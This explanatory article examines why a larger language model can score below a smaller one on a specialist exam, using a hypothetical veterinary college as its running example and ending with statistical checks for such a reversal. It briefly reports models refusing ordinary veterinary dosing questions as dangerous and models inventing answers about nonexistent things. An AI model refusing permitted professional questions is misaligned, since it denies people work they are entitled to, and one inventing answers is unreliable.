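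Answer extraction can be very accurate when the prompt clearly asks for a letter. *Promptception* compared extracted answers with a human reading of the replies, and the two agreed on 99.7% of answers for InternVL2.5-38B and 99.3% for GPT-4o. At that accuracy, extraction errors could explain a gap of at most one percentage point.

Each unreadable reply can also explain at most one question of the drop. If only eight of the 200 replies from the college's largest model were unreadable, reading them correctly would cut the middle model's lead from 14 questions to no fewer than six. If 30 were unreadable, errors in extracting the answers could explain the whole drop. The count has to include replies from which the program took the wrong letter, as in the example of the cat.

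### Scores below chance

A score well below chance is a reason to check the scoring before drawing any conclusion about knowledge. In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) tested seven sizes of Meta's OPT and five of Pythia on 250 four-option mathematics questions from MMLU. Every model scored about 19–20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, although their loss on the task fell by 31% as they grew. Marín concludes that these families gain little accuracy on knowledge tasks beyond 1–2 billion parameters, and that the models learn to give wrong answers with confidence.

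A simpler explanation is that the OPT models may all have chosen the same letter almost every time, which would give each a score close to that letter's share of the answer key. Their scores ranged from 19.2% to 20.4%, a difference of only three questions. If seven models had guessed independently, the best would typically have beaten the worst by about 17 questions, so these models were probably giving nearly the same answers. Marín doesn't say how he obtained the models' answers, so this can't be confirmed, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that small models strongly favour A.

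Marín's loss for the correct answer fell from 3.1 to 2.1. If he measured it on the answer letter using natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct letter rose from about 0.05 to 0.12, still below the 0.25 that an equal split among four letters would give. The larger models may simply have learned that a letter should come next, so the fall in loss doesn't show growing confidence in wrong answers either.

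Another experiment in the same paper also used MMLU but gave very different scores for two of the OPT models, 50.0% for the 2.7B and 43.8% for the 6.7B. These match 8 and 7 correct answers out of 16. A model that answers 20% of questions correctly would have less than a 1% chance of getting 8 or more right out of 16, so the two experiments probably used different kinds of questions or different scoring.

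Pythia's results after fine-tuning are further evidence against a ceiling. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that Pythia scored at chance on MMLU, but after every model received the same fine-tuning, its scores rose with scale much as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 did. They used the whole of MMLU, so results on mathematics alone might differ. Even so, the flat 19–20% is only weak evidence that larger Pythia models know no more than smaller ones.

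A model can score below chance even when the scoring is sound. In *On the Limits of Scale*, the 30B mixture-of-experts version of InternVL3.5 scored 2.3% on 132 questions that asked which of four images was a real photograph. The 2B model scored 23.5%, about what guessing would give. Reordering the options never raised the larger model's score by more than eight points, so a preference for one answer letter can't be the cause, and the team extracted an answer from all but a few replies. To be wrong that consistently, a model has to detect something about the right answer and then avoid it. It would score like this if it tended to choose the most obviously artificial image. In that case, the larger model would be better than the 2B model at telling real images from fakes, despite its much lower score.

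### "I don't know" marked as an error

Plain accuracy gives no credit for declining to answer, so a cautious model scores lower than one with the same knowledge that always guesses. The medical coding test contains a likely example. The instructions allowed models to leave the answer blank if no code fitted, and GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper and presumably smaller model. (OpenAI hasn't disclosed either size.)

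De Almeida and colleagues scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's codes that were right. Recall, as they define it, falls when a model gives no code even though the list contained a suitable one. With ten search results, GPT-4o had higher precision (81.7% against 76.9%) but much lower recall (72.0% against 92.5%).

| Model | Right code | Wrong code | Suitable code available, none given | F1 |
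|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 254 | 57 | 99 | 0.765 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 307 | 92 | 25 | 0.840 |

Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for a wrong code. If a right code earns one mark and a blank earns nothing, GPT-4o-mini leads by 215 to 197 when a wrong code loses one mark, but GPT-4o leads by 140 to 123 when a wrong code loses two. The order changes at a penalty of about one and a half marks. A hospital that finds wrong codes expensive to correct might reasonably prefer GPT-4o.

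In other model families, the larger model is less cautious. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 plausible names for things that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry". They asked models what these things were, when and where they originated, and whether they existed. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply declined to answer, and any other reply counted as an invention.

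The table shows the average invention rate across four kinds of question, each asked about both technical terms and named entities such as festivals and conferences. The last column shows the rate for one combination of question and subject type.

| Model | Average invention rate (%) | Asked where an invented entity was located or took place (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 21.4 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13.2 | 24.8 |
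| Qwen3 8B | 8.9 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.3 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.7 | 36.2 |

Qwen3 improves up to 14B and then gets much worse at 32B. Each rate is based on roughly a thousand names, so the gaps are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions. The errors seem to come mostly from models accepting the premise of a question. When Jung and Gonen asked directly whether a technical term existed, Qwen3 32B was wrong only 3.8% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the 14B model, and Llama 3 70B did better than the 8B.

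Across eight models, the rate of declining to answer about invented names correlated strongly with the rate for rare real names (0.76), but only weakly with the rate for common ones (0.32). This pattern is relevant to specialised subjects because they contain many rare terms.

Like longer reasoning, a greater readiness to answer could lower the larger model's score only on an exam that penalises errors. On a four-option exam, blind guessing gains nothing on average if each error loses a third of a mark, and it lowers the expected score if the penalty is larger. On an exam without a penalty, caution may instead lower the smaller model's score. Jung and Gonen found that the models most likely to decline questions about invented names also tended to decline more questions about real ones.

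Safety refusals cause the same difficulty. A question about the fatal dose of a sedative is ordinary in veterinary training, but a model may refuse to answer it because it seems dangerous. If the college marks the refusal as an error, the score will understate what the model knows about drugs. Reporting right answers, wrong answers, "I don't know" replies and refusals separately for each model size would show whether the largest model gave more wrong answers or answered fewer questions.

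## Can a larger model know less about a specialised subject?

A larger model can store less knowledge of a subject than a smaller one in its family, but its size is unlikely to be the reason. When a developer trains several sizes on the same text, the larger ones should retain at least as many of the rare facts in it, and the few controlled experiments support this. If the veterinary college's largest model really does store less knowledge of animal medicines than the middle-sized one, the developer probably trained the two differently.

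### Why larger models should retain more rare facts

Most facts appear in very few documents, and researchers call these rare facts the long tail. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how accuracy on a question varies with the number of relevant training documents. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176B parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

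To check whether models do worse on questions about rare facts only because those questions are harder, the researchers trained a 4.8B-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to certain questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions for which many documents had been removed, so the number of relevant documents in the training data affects what a model learns.

On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy across the BLOOM family also rose almost linearly with the logarithm of parameter count. But the slope was so shallow that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on these questions.

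A larger model can also store more knowledge. An earlier instalment of *Physics of Language Models*, by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), estimated how much models can store by training them on invented biographies. Models of many sizes stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when each appeared 100 times. Picking out one university from a list of 300 takes about eight bits, so at the higher rate a model with a billion parameters could store over 200 million facts of that kind. Storage grew in proportion to size, so this result gives no reason to expect a larger model to store less.

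Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain which facts a small model leaves out. In their simplified mathematical model, each task requires the network to learn several features. The value of learning a feature is

u = πλ

where π is how often the task appears in the data and λ is how much the feature contributes to solving it. A network with room for N features ends up with the N most valuable ones.

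Suppose 99% of the training data concerns a common subject and 1% a rare one, and that within each subject the features contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by frequency, the rare subject's most important feature has a value of 0.01, which ranks it tenth, behind nine features of the common subject. A network with room for nine features therefore learns only about the common subject. A larger network with room for ten learns the same nine features plus the most important one from the rare subject, so under this theory extra size only adds knowledge.

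The theory also describes how a small network forgets rare examples. Each one shifts the network's parameters slightly, but the many common examples that follow shift them back before the next rare one arrives. A larger network has already learned most of the common material, so common examples change it less and it retains more of what it learned from the rare ones. When Huang and colleagues delivered the same number of rare examples in more widely spaced batches, small networks forgot much more than large ones.

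Huang and colleagues then trained real language models, using the OLMo design at five sizes from 4M to 4B parameters. They mixed two artificial tasks into ordinary training text, one of which was to learn a hidden ordering of 100 arbitrary tokens. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions of the tasks. However, these tasks require a general rule, whereas a drug exam also tests isolated facts. They also didn't test models above 4B parameters, or models trained on far more text than is usual for their size.

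### When every size sees the same text

*Neurograf v1* (Rotaru, 2026) describes Neurograf, a family of Romanian language models in five sizes, all trained on the same 131 billion tokens in the same order. This allows a rare test of the question on real facts. Rotaru tested the base models on 1,000 questions from the Romanian edition of *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, using text scoring.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Training tokens per parameter |
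|---|---|---|
| 160M | 35.9 | 791 |
| 560M | 42.2 | 224 |
| 1.5B | 51.6 | about 87 |
| 3.2B | 61.4 | about 41 |
| 6B | 65.0 | 22 |

Accuracy rose with each increase in model size, even though the small models had far more text for each parameter. The models ranked in the same order when Rotaru changed how he adjusted for answer length. Each size had only one training run, but the overall gain of 29 points is much too large to be explained by the training seed.

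The line fitted to the scores slopes upwards in all twelve question topics. It is steepest in history, at 25.7 points for each tenfold increase in size, and shallowest in science and technology, at 13.1 points, where the scores also follow the line least closely. The 95% intervals are wide in small topics such as medicine and religion. The line can also slope upwards even if scores drop between two neighbouring sizes. The average topic has only about 83 questions. With so few, a true gain of 3.6 points, the overall difference between the 3.2B and 6B models, would look like a loss about a quarter of the time.

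Rotaru also tracked individual questions during training. Between consecutive checkpoints, tens of answers, and sometimes more than a hundred, changed from right to wrong or back, even when the total score barely moved. He warns against calling this forgetting, because two nearly tied options can easily swap places. For the same reason, when the college's middle model gets a question right and its largest model gets it wrong, the largest model may still have learned the fact.

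Exams test only the facts that an examiner thought to ask about. In *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead used a program that prompted each of three models to divide a subject into ever narrower topics and list statements about each one. The program then removed duplicates and statements with no real content. A model's recall is the share of the three models' combined statements that it supplied.

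| Subject | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Llama 3.1 70B (%) | Llama 3.1 405B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 25.8 | 39.4 | 37.8 |
| Machine learning systems | 25.5 | 36.4 | 42.2 |
| Probabilistic methods | 30.5 | 34.9 | 37.1 |
| Average | 27.3 | 36.9 | 39.0 |

Average recall rises with size, though much less after 70B. Recall on deep learning peaks before the largest size, but then drops by only 1.6 points. Changing the rules for spotting duplicates moved recall by up to 1.7 points, so the drop is weak evidence that the 405B model knows less about the subject. Recall also depends on how many different things a model writes before the program stops prompting it, so a model that repeats itself more will score lower even if it could recognise just as many facts.

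### Poor coverage predicts a flat curve

If the training data contains almost nothing about a subject, no model can learn much about it, whatever its size. All the models will then score about the same, mostly from guesswork and general knowledge, and their ranking will be random. Poor coverage can therefore explain why the largest model does no better than the others, but not why it would know less.

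The gain from increasing a model's size can vary widely with the obscurity of the facts tested. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models on about 1,300 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity. A tenfold increase in size added about 16 points over the whole test, but 29.7 points at the fourth level and only 2.2 at the seventh and most obscure level.

Given those slopes, doubling a model's size would add about nine points to its score at the fourth level and 0.7 at the seventh. If the larger and smaller models answered the same 200 questions at each level, with the usual standard error for such a comparison, the larger one would score lower less than 1% of the time at the fourth level. At the seventh, where a typical model scores about 8%, it would score lower more than a third of the time, even though it knows slightly more.

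Li's method exaggerates the contrast between levels. He sorted questions by which of six reference models could answer them, so the fourth level consists of questions that Qwen3 235B got right and Qwen3 32B got wrong. He also dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a weaker reference model had answered them correctly and a stronger one hadn't. The test can show the general effect of size, but not how often such reversals occur.

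Coverage can also vary within a subject. For well-known institutions and places, the models in Li's study recalled the name 73% of the time but the founding year only 47% of the time. A widely used animal medicine may appear in thousands of documents, very few of which give the correct dose for a ferret. Scores on an exam made up mainly of doses could therefore stay flat as models get larger, even if the models are familiar with the drugs.

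*CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) includes a real specialist exam with 53 questions about ISA/IEC 62443, a set of standards for protecting industrial control systems from cyberattack. On the hardest third of the questions, accuracy hardly changed with model size, and even the largest models scored below 40%. The researchers conclude that size alone isn't enough for a model to have this kind of formal knowledge, and suggest that web text contains too little of it.

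That evidence is weaker than it sounds, partly because the hardest third has only about 17 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 11 points. The researchers also chose these questions because the models as a group did badly on them. If the large models had learned the answer to a question, the question's average score would have been higher and it might not have been in the hardest third, so selecting questions this way tends to flatten the curve.

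The full set of 53 questions gives a better view of individual families. Gemma 3 looks flat, with 21 correct answers at 4B, 23 at 12B and 20 at 27B. The 12B model scored highest, but it beat the 27B model by only three questions. The dense Qwen3 models improved from 32 correct answers (60.4%) at 8B to 38 (71.7%) at 32B. Even Qwen3 8B scored far above every Gemma 3 model, so this subject isn't equally hard for all families. Qwen3's training data may contain more about the standards, or it may include some of the questions themselves, which Keppler and colleagues collected from public exam-preparation websites.

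Poor coverage alone also can't explain the telecoms result that Xiao and colleagues attribute to vendor documentation. A shortage of manuals would lower the scores of both Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B and leave them close together. It could put the 32B model ahead only if that model had been trained on more of the manuals or had retained more from them. But the Qwen Team describes the same pretraining data for every size of Qwen3, and the 235B model should retain more because it has more total parameters.

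### How models in one family differ

Developers often change the training recipe from one model size to another. The table covers three model families that often appear in studies of reversals, with details from the Qwen Team's report, Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Post-training is everything a developer does after pretraining to turn a base model into an assistant.

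| Family | Pretraining text | Other differences between sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4, 12 and 14 trillion tokens for the 4B, 12B and 27B models | All sizes learned partly from a teacher model's predictions |
| Qwen3 | About 36 trillion tokens for every size | In post-training, models up to 14B and the 30B MoE model learned from larger Qwen3 models, while the 32B and 235B models went through a longer process |
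| Llama 3.1 | About 15 trillion tokens for every size | Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones in post-training |

The larger Gemma 3 models were trained on more text than the smaller ones, so a shortage of training text probably doesn't explain why the 27B model scored lower than the 12B on pathology and corporate finance questions. The 27B model was trained on fewer tokens per parameter, but so was the largest Neurograf model, which still scored best. Google doesn't publish the training data, so outsiders can't check whether medical or financial text made up the same share of it for both Gemma models.

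Jung and Gonen found a jump in invented answers between the 14B and 32B Qwen3 models, which is also where Qwen3's recipe changes. The new recipe could explain the jump just as well as size could, but it can't be the full explanation, because Llama 3 showed a similar jump.

The mix of training text can matter more than model size. In the biography experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li diluted the useful facts with seven times as much worthless text. When each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored about one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the worthless text. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, the loss was small. If a developer added a lot of low-quality text to only the largest model's training data, that model could learn fewer rare facts than a model half its size.

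Extra training on one subject also shifts exam results. In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) further trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B parameters on Portuguese web pages. Some were trained on a general collection, and others only on pages about law, medicine or accounting. All received the same amount of training. On Brazilian professional exams, the specialised model assigned the correct answer a higher probability than the general one at every size and in all three fields.

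Both groups also improved with size, so the experiment didn't produce a reversal. But it shows how a developer could cause one by giving the middle-sized model more text about the subject than the largest one.

Rotaru's comparison with models from outside the Neurograf family shows how large such an effect can be. RoLlama2 7B, a version of Llama 2 that its developers trained further on Romanian text, scored 69.5% on general-knowledge questions and 53.1% on questions about Romania. Neurograf 3.2B, which learned from Romanian text from the start, scored 66.3% and 67.4%. The smaller model was slightly behind on general knowledge but 14 points ahead on Romania. Because the models come from different families, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but a developer who varied the data that much within one family could produce the same result.

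The largest model can also lose knowledge through quantisation (storing each parameter in fewer bits), which puts it at a disadvantage if a tester compresses only that model. Allen-Zhu and Li found that storing parameters in eight bits did not reduce capacity, but storing them in four reduced it from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. At those rates, a 27B model stored in four bits could hold about 19 billion bits of knowledge, compared with about 24 billion for an uncompressed 12B model. The loss should be smaller in practice, because these figures are for one compression method and for models filled to capacity with facts.

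### Total or active parameters

For factual knowledge, total parameters are a better measure of an MoE model's size than active parameters. Among the 41 MoE models in Li's study, total size explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active size explained 41%. In the biography experiments, an MoE model that used under 9% of its parameters for each token stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than a dense model of the same total size.

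Whether a family appears to have a reversal can still depend on the choice. The table arranges the same Qwen3 scores from CyberCertBench in three ways. The Cisco exam has 200 questions on computer networks.

| Order | Models | Cisco (%) | ISA/IEC 62443 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total size | 8B, 14B, 30B MoE, 32B, 235B MoE | 67.0, 74.0, 67.0, 79.0, 80.5 | 60.4, 71.1, 66.0, 71.7, 73.6 |
| Active size | 30B MoE, 8B, 14B, 235B MoE, 32B | 67.0, 67.0, 74.0, 80.5, 79.0 | 66.0, 60.4, 71.1, 73.6, 71.7 |
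| Dense models only | 8B, 14B, 32B | 67.0, 74.0, 79.0 | 60.4, 71.1, 71.7 |

When the models are ordered by total parameters, the Cisco scores drop seven points between the 14B and 30B models. Ordering them by active parameters removes that drop, but it puts the 235B model before the lower-scoring 32B model, so scores peak before the largest model. Among the dense models, no larger model scores lower than a smaller one on either exam.

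Even among dense models alone, scores don't always rise with size. On 141 questions about products from the security company Fortinet, the dense models scored 50.4%, 53.0% (at 14B) and 49.6%, in order of size. The drop after 14B is about five questions, well within the range of chance. When *On the Limits of Scale* counted only dense models, about half of the original reversals also remained.

The number of active parameters may matter more when a question needs reasoning as well as recall, which would fit the 30B model's low score on MATH. The MoE model could show the same weakness on a specialist exam with many dose calculations, even if it stores more facts about the drugs.

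### How a larger model could really lose knowledge

Differences in training are the simplest explanation for a real loss, but a larger model may also have learned a common error more thoroughly. Many pet owners believe that garlic keeps fleas off dogs, and a model that imitates human writing well may repeat the claim. TruthfulQA gives direct evidence of this effect for popular misconceptions in models from 2021 and earlier. It doesn't show that the effect extends to specialist facts that few people write about.

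Some of Li's results suggest that a larger model usually doesn't know less about a specialised subject. He compared pairs of models from different companies on rare facts that both had got wrong, and their wrong answers almost never matched. They should have matched often if the models had picked up their errors from widely copied text, so most of these errors look like separate guesses. His questions were open-ended, though, and a multiple-choice exam could lead several models to the same mistake.

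A larger model may also be more likely to choose a plausible wrong option. Suppose the college asks which of four antibiotics is unsafe for rabbits. A small model that knows nothing about them guesses and is right a quarter of the time. A larger model has learned that one of the four is dangerous to many other animals, so it wrongly picks that one. It knows more about antibiotics than the small model but scores lower on the question. *On the Limits of Scale* suggests this explanation for its knowledge test results but does not test it.

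There is better evidence that later training can reduce what a model can report. Yang and colleagues compared two 7B models from the Qwen2.5 family, a general assistant and a version specialised for programming. They pooled the two models' statements and measured each model's share of the total.

| Subject | General model's recall (%) | Programming model's recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 57.7 | 42.2 |
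| Machine learning systems | 61.4 | 40.4 |
| Probabilistic methods | 66.7 | 34.0 |

The programming model supplied fewer statements in every subject, and the gap was widest in the one furthest from programming. Yang and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. But Alibaba also trained the programming model on trillions of extra tokens, mostly code, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. It also can't show whether the model lost the missing facts or just no longer includes them in its answers.

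Both models are the same size, so this experiment doesn't show that larger models lose more. Malaquias Junior and colleagues found that their larger specialised models forgot less than the smaller ones when tested on general exam questions in English, partly because they needed less extra training to reach their best result. The 14B legal model reached its best exam result after 12.6 billion tokens, while the 1.5B model needed 33.6 billion.

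There is one hint that specialised training can do more harm to larger models. Malaquias Junior and colleagues describe an earlier project that trained mixture-of-experts models of 54B and 141B parameters on 540 billion tokens of legal text. Results generally improved with scale but got worse on certain tasks.

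## How should an evaluator check whether a reversal is real?

When the largest model scores below a smaller one, an evaluator can't tell from the scores alone whether the cause is chance, the prompt, the scoring, the training or a real gap in knowledge. Some checks take minutes and others take weeks of an examiner's time, so it makes sense to start with the quickest and stop if the reversal disappears.

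### Confirm what was run

The evaluator should first check that each score belongs to the model named beside it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in its guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), that two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has quantised it. The guidance recommends trying a small set of questions, starting with as few as two to five, and comparing the results with published scores. That few would reveal only a gross fault, so a few hundred from a public benchmark would be safer. If the largest model then scores 15 points below its developer's figure and the middle model matches its own, the evaluator has a faulty copy of the largest model.

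Default settings can also differ between models in the same family. In the Hugging Face forum discussion *Need feedback on my research*, a contributor found that the official Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B models came with a repetition penalty of 1.1, while the 3B model came with one of 1.05. This penalty discourages a model from reusing words that have already appeared. A tester who accepts the defaults therefore runs the 3B model with a different setting from the two smaller ones, so it is better to set every option explicitly.

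Using one prompt for both models isn't always the fairest test of knowledge. The International Network recommends marking all models by the same rules but allows different prompts when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. If the larger model scores below the smaller one with a shared prompt but above it when each has its own best prompt, the larger model has the knowledge but needs the right prompt to show it. An evaluator who tunes prompts should put equal effort into both models and tune on questions that won't count towards the final score.

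### Read the replies

The next step is to read both models' raw replies to every question that was marked correct for only one of them, whether the larger or the smaller. An evaluator who looks for scoring errors only where the larger model lost will shrink the gap even if such errors affect both models equally.

A simple tally of outcomes for each model is enough. Hu and colleagues record each reply as right, wrong, or no valid answer. It helps to divide the last group into misread replies, replies that hit the length limit, and refusals. If these are much more common for the larger model, the gap is at least partly a scoring problem.

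Checking the answer key requires a subject expert, who should answer each question before seeing the official answer. In *On the Limits of Scale*, GPT-5.4 flagged a much smaller share of questions as faulty or ambiguous than the human reviewers did. One reason may be that its instructions included the official answer and stated which reply was correct. Another may be that the human sample included extra questions that a language model had already flagged.

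Raw replies can also reveal unexpected failures. The forum discussion began with a reversal in which Qwen2.5 3B did worse than the 0.5B and 1.5B models at reproducing information from its prompt. The contributor found a similar pattern in a small experiment, which they described as "not rigorous". In several cases the 3B model skipped the first record or two and then copied the rest accurately, so its errors were often due to starting in the wrong place rather than to poor memory. Small changes to the prompt fixed many of these cases. It is unknown whether the same fault caused the original result.

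The contributor also suggests testing the scoring program on made-up replies. For a multiple-choice exam, these could include a bare letter, a drug name with no letter, a reply that rejects A before choosing C, and one that stops mid-sentence. After any correction, the evaluator should rescore every reply, since a program that misread replies to the discordant questions has probably misread others too.

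If a language model marks open-ended answers, a person should check a sample of its marks for each size of model tested. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) says it is common practice to calculate statistics directly from a judge model's raw scores, but argues that this is far too risky.

Suppose the veterinary college makes these checks and rescores all 400 replies from its middle and largest models. The largest model gains six marks and the middle model gains one, so the middle model's lead falls from 14 questions to nine, or 4.5 percentage points.

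### Run a paired test

The college can now sort its 200 questions by which of the two models answered correctly.

| | Largest model right | Largest model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Middle model right** | 103 | 24 |
| **Middle model wrong** | 15 | 58 |

McNemar's test uses only the 39 discordant questions and treats them as coin tosses. The p-value is the probability that 39 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 15, in either direction:

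p = 2 × [C(39,24) + C(39,25) + … + C(39,39)] / 2³⁹ ≈ 0.20

Here C(39,24) is the number of ways to choose 24 questions from 39. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven on about one exam in five, so the result is weak evidence of a real difference. With 39 discordant questions, p < 0.05 requires a split of at least 27 to 12.

If the questions that only one model answered correctly (the discordant questions) were split 10 to 1, the same nine-question lead would give p = 0.012. In *On the Limits of Scale*, only 19 of the cases with a lead of five to seven questions had p < 0.05. Those 19 had a median of nine discordant questions, compared with 26 for the rest.

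That team counted only splits in favour of the smaller model. Doing the same would halve the college's p-value to 0.10. A one-sided test like this is reasonable if the evaluator chose the direction before seeing the scores. The college didn't, so it should use the two-sided value.

The college's results are compatible with both a large reversal and no reversal. The standard error of the paired difference is 3.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from a 10.6-point lead for the middle model to a 1.6-point lead for the largest. The p-value of 0.20 therefore doesn't show that the models are equally good.

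Intervals like this one treat an average as normally distributed, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies when there are enough questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests on which they knew the models' true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval for one model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Intervals for paired comparisons were also too narrow on small tests. The exact form of McNemar's test avoids this problem because it doesn't use the normal approximation.

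The error is worst on small subtopics. If a model gets all 12 questions on anaesthetics right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's accuracy were certainly 100%. One alternative that Bowyer and colleagues recommend starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then updates on the results. For 12 right out of 12, it gives an interval from about 75% to just under 100%.

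### Work out how many questions the test needs

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a difference that really exists. For two models that answer the same questions once each, the number of questions needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

where d is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right, and δ is the true gap in accuracy. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power. This is a simplified form of a formula given by Miller. If the models disagree on 20% of questions, it gives these numbers:

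| True gap | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 2 points | about 3,900 |
| 3 points | about 1,750 |
| 5 points | about 625 |
| 10 points | about 160 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions. With 200 questions, the college can reliably detect only gaps of about nine points or more. If the middle model is really 4.5 points better, the college would find a significant difference only about 30% of the time with an exam of this length. Miller advises that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, which is enough to detect a gap of about four points at this rate of disagreement.

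Asking each question several times can partly make up for a short exam. In Miller's 198-question example, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### Allow for related questions

These calculations treat every question as independent, but the college's 200 questions may cover only 20 drugs, with ten questions on each. To allow for this, a common approximation multiplies the variance by

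1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions in each group. Here ρ is the correlation, within a group, between the two models' differences in marks. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large. The standard error rises from 3.1 points to 4.3, and the 200 questions carry about as much information as 105 independent ones. The number needed to detect a five-point gap grows from about 625 to nearly 1,200, and writing questions about new drugs would help more than writing further questions about the same 20.

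An evaluator who already has the results doesn't need to guess ρ. For each question, let x be 1 if only the smaller model was right, −1 if only the larger was right, and 0 otherwise. Miller's clustered standard error for the difference can be written as

SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ over groups ( Σ within the group (x − x̄) )² ]

where x̄ is the average of x over the whole exam. Differences within a group that all point the same way add up before squaring, which makes the standard error larger, while opposite differences cancel.

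The size of the correction varies a lot between tests. On MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, Miller found that the correction nearly doubled the standard error, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, it raised the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.51 points.

The clustered formula also relies on the central limit theorem, which here requires many groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its intervals were too narrow on small tests. With only 20 drugs, the college should treat even the corrected interval as too narrow.

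An evaluator should also check whether one group of related questions accounts for the whole result. If eight of the 24 questions that only the middle model got right are about the same sedative, removing them leaves a split of 16 to 15. The college would then have evidence about that sedative but almost none about animal medicines in general.

### Correct for the number of comparisons

Five model sizes form ten pairs, so if the college tests every pair on 12 subjects, it makes 120 comparisons. Even if all five models were equally good, about six of these could have p < 0.05 by chance, and about half of those would favour the smaller model.

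The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false findings among the results an evaluator reports as significant. To keep that share below 5%, the evaluator ranks all m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with 0.05 × k/m. The evaluator then finds the largest k whose p-value is at or below its limit, and accepts that result and every one ranked above it. Here is an invented example with ten comparisons:

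| Rank | p-value | Limit | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.020 | No |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | No |
| 6–10 | all above 0.10 | 0.030–0.050 | No |

Five of the p-values are below 0.05, but only three results remain significant after correction. The second is just over its own limit but still counts as significant because the third is under its limit.

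The number of comparisons, m, has to cover every comparison the evaluator looked at, including those that showed nothing interesting. If the college noticed the animal medicines result while looking through a table of 120 comparisons, it should correct for 120, even if it calculated only one p-value.

### Vary the prompt, format, option order and seed

A reversal that appears with only one way of asking the questions is weak evidence of how well the models know the subject. The college could use four prompts, including one with worked examples and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. With four option orders and three decoding seeds, each model would answer each question 48 times. A smaller run that scores the text of each option, without letters, would test the effect of the format.

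Both models have to answer all 200 questions every time. Rerunning only the questions that the larger model got wrong would create the same selection problem that the brevity study had.

The college should average each model's 48 answers to a question into one score, then calculate the paired standard error from the 200 differences between the models' scores. The 48 answers aren't independent evidence about the subject, and treating all 9,600 answers from a model as independent could make the standard error nearly seven times too small.

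If the smaller model leads under almost every combination of settings, the difference between these two models on these questions is probably stable. If the lead changes mainly with the decoding seed, it was due to random variation in the sampled answers. If it changes direction with the prompt or format, neither model is consistently ahead, and the useful finding is the range of results. If the larger model falls behind only when it has to answer immediately, it may need to write out its reasoning before it can use the knowledge it has.

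In *On the Limits of Scale*, asking models for step-by-step reasoning reduced the number of significant reversals from 54 to 18. Both counts use the same correction for 375 tests, but the way the team selected the cases probably explains some of the fall.

### Write new questions

All the checks so far reuse the same 200 questions. If those happen to suit the middle model, it will keep its lead in every rerun. The final check, which takes the most work, is to write new questions on the same subject.

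An evaluator who found the reversal by searching needs to test it on new questions, because searching tends to pick out results that chance has exaggerated. On the college's exam, a lead has to reach about 7.5 points to be significant. If the real gap is two points, any significant result in the right direction will be at least about 3.75 times too large. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction reduces false findings but doesn't correct this exaggeration.

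Someone who hasn't seen the models' answers should write the questions from the same syllabus. Before testing the models, the college should write down which two it will compare, the prompt, the scoring rule, the number of questions and the statistical test. The International Network considers this practice, called preregistration, best practice. Because the college has fixed one comparison in advance, it no longer needs to correct for the 120 comparisons it looked at earlier, and it can use a one-sided test.

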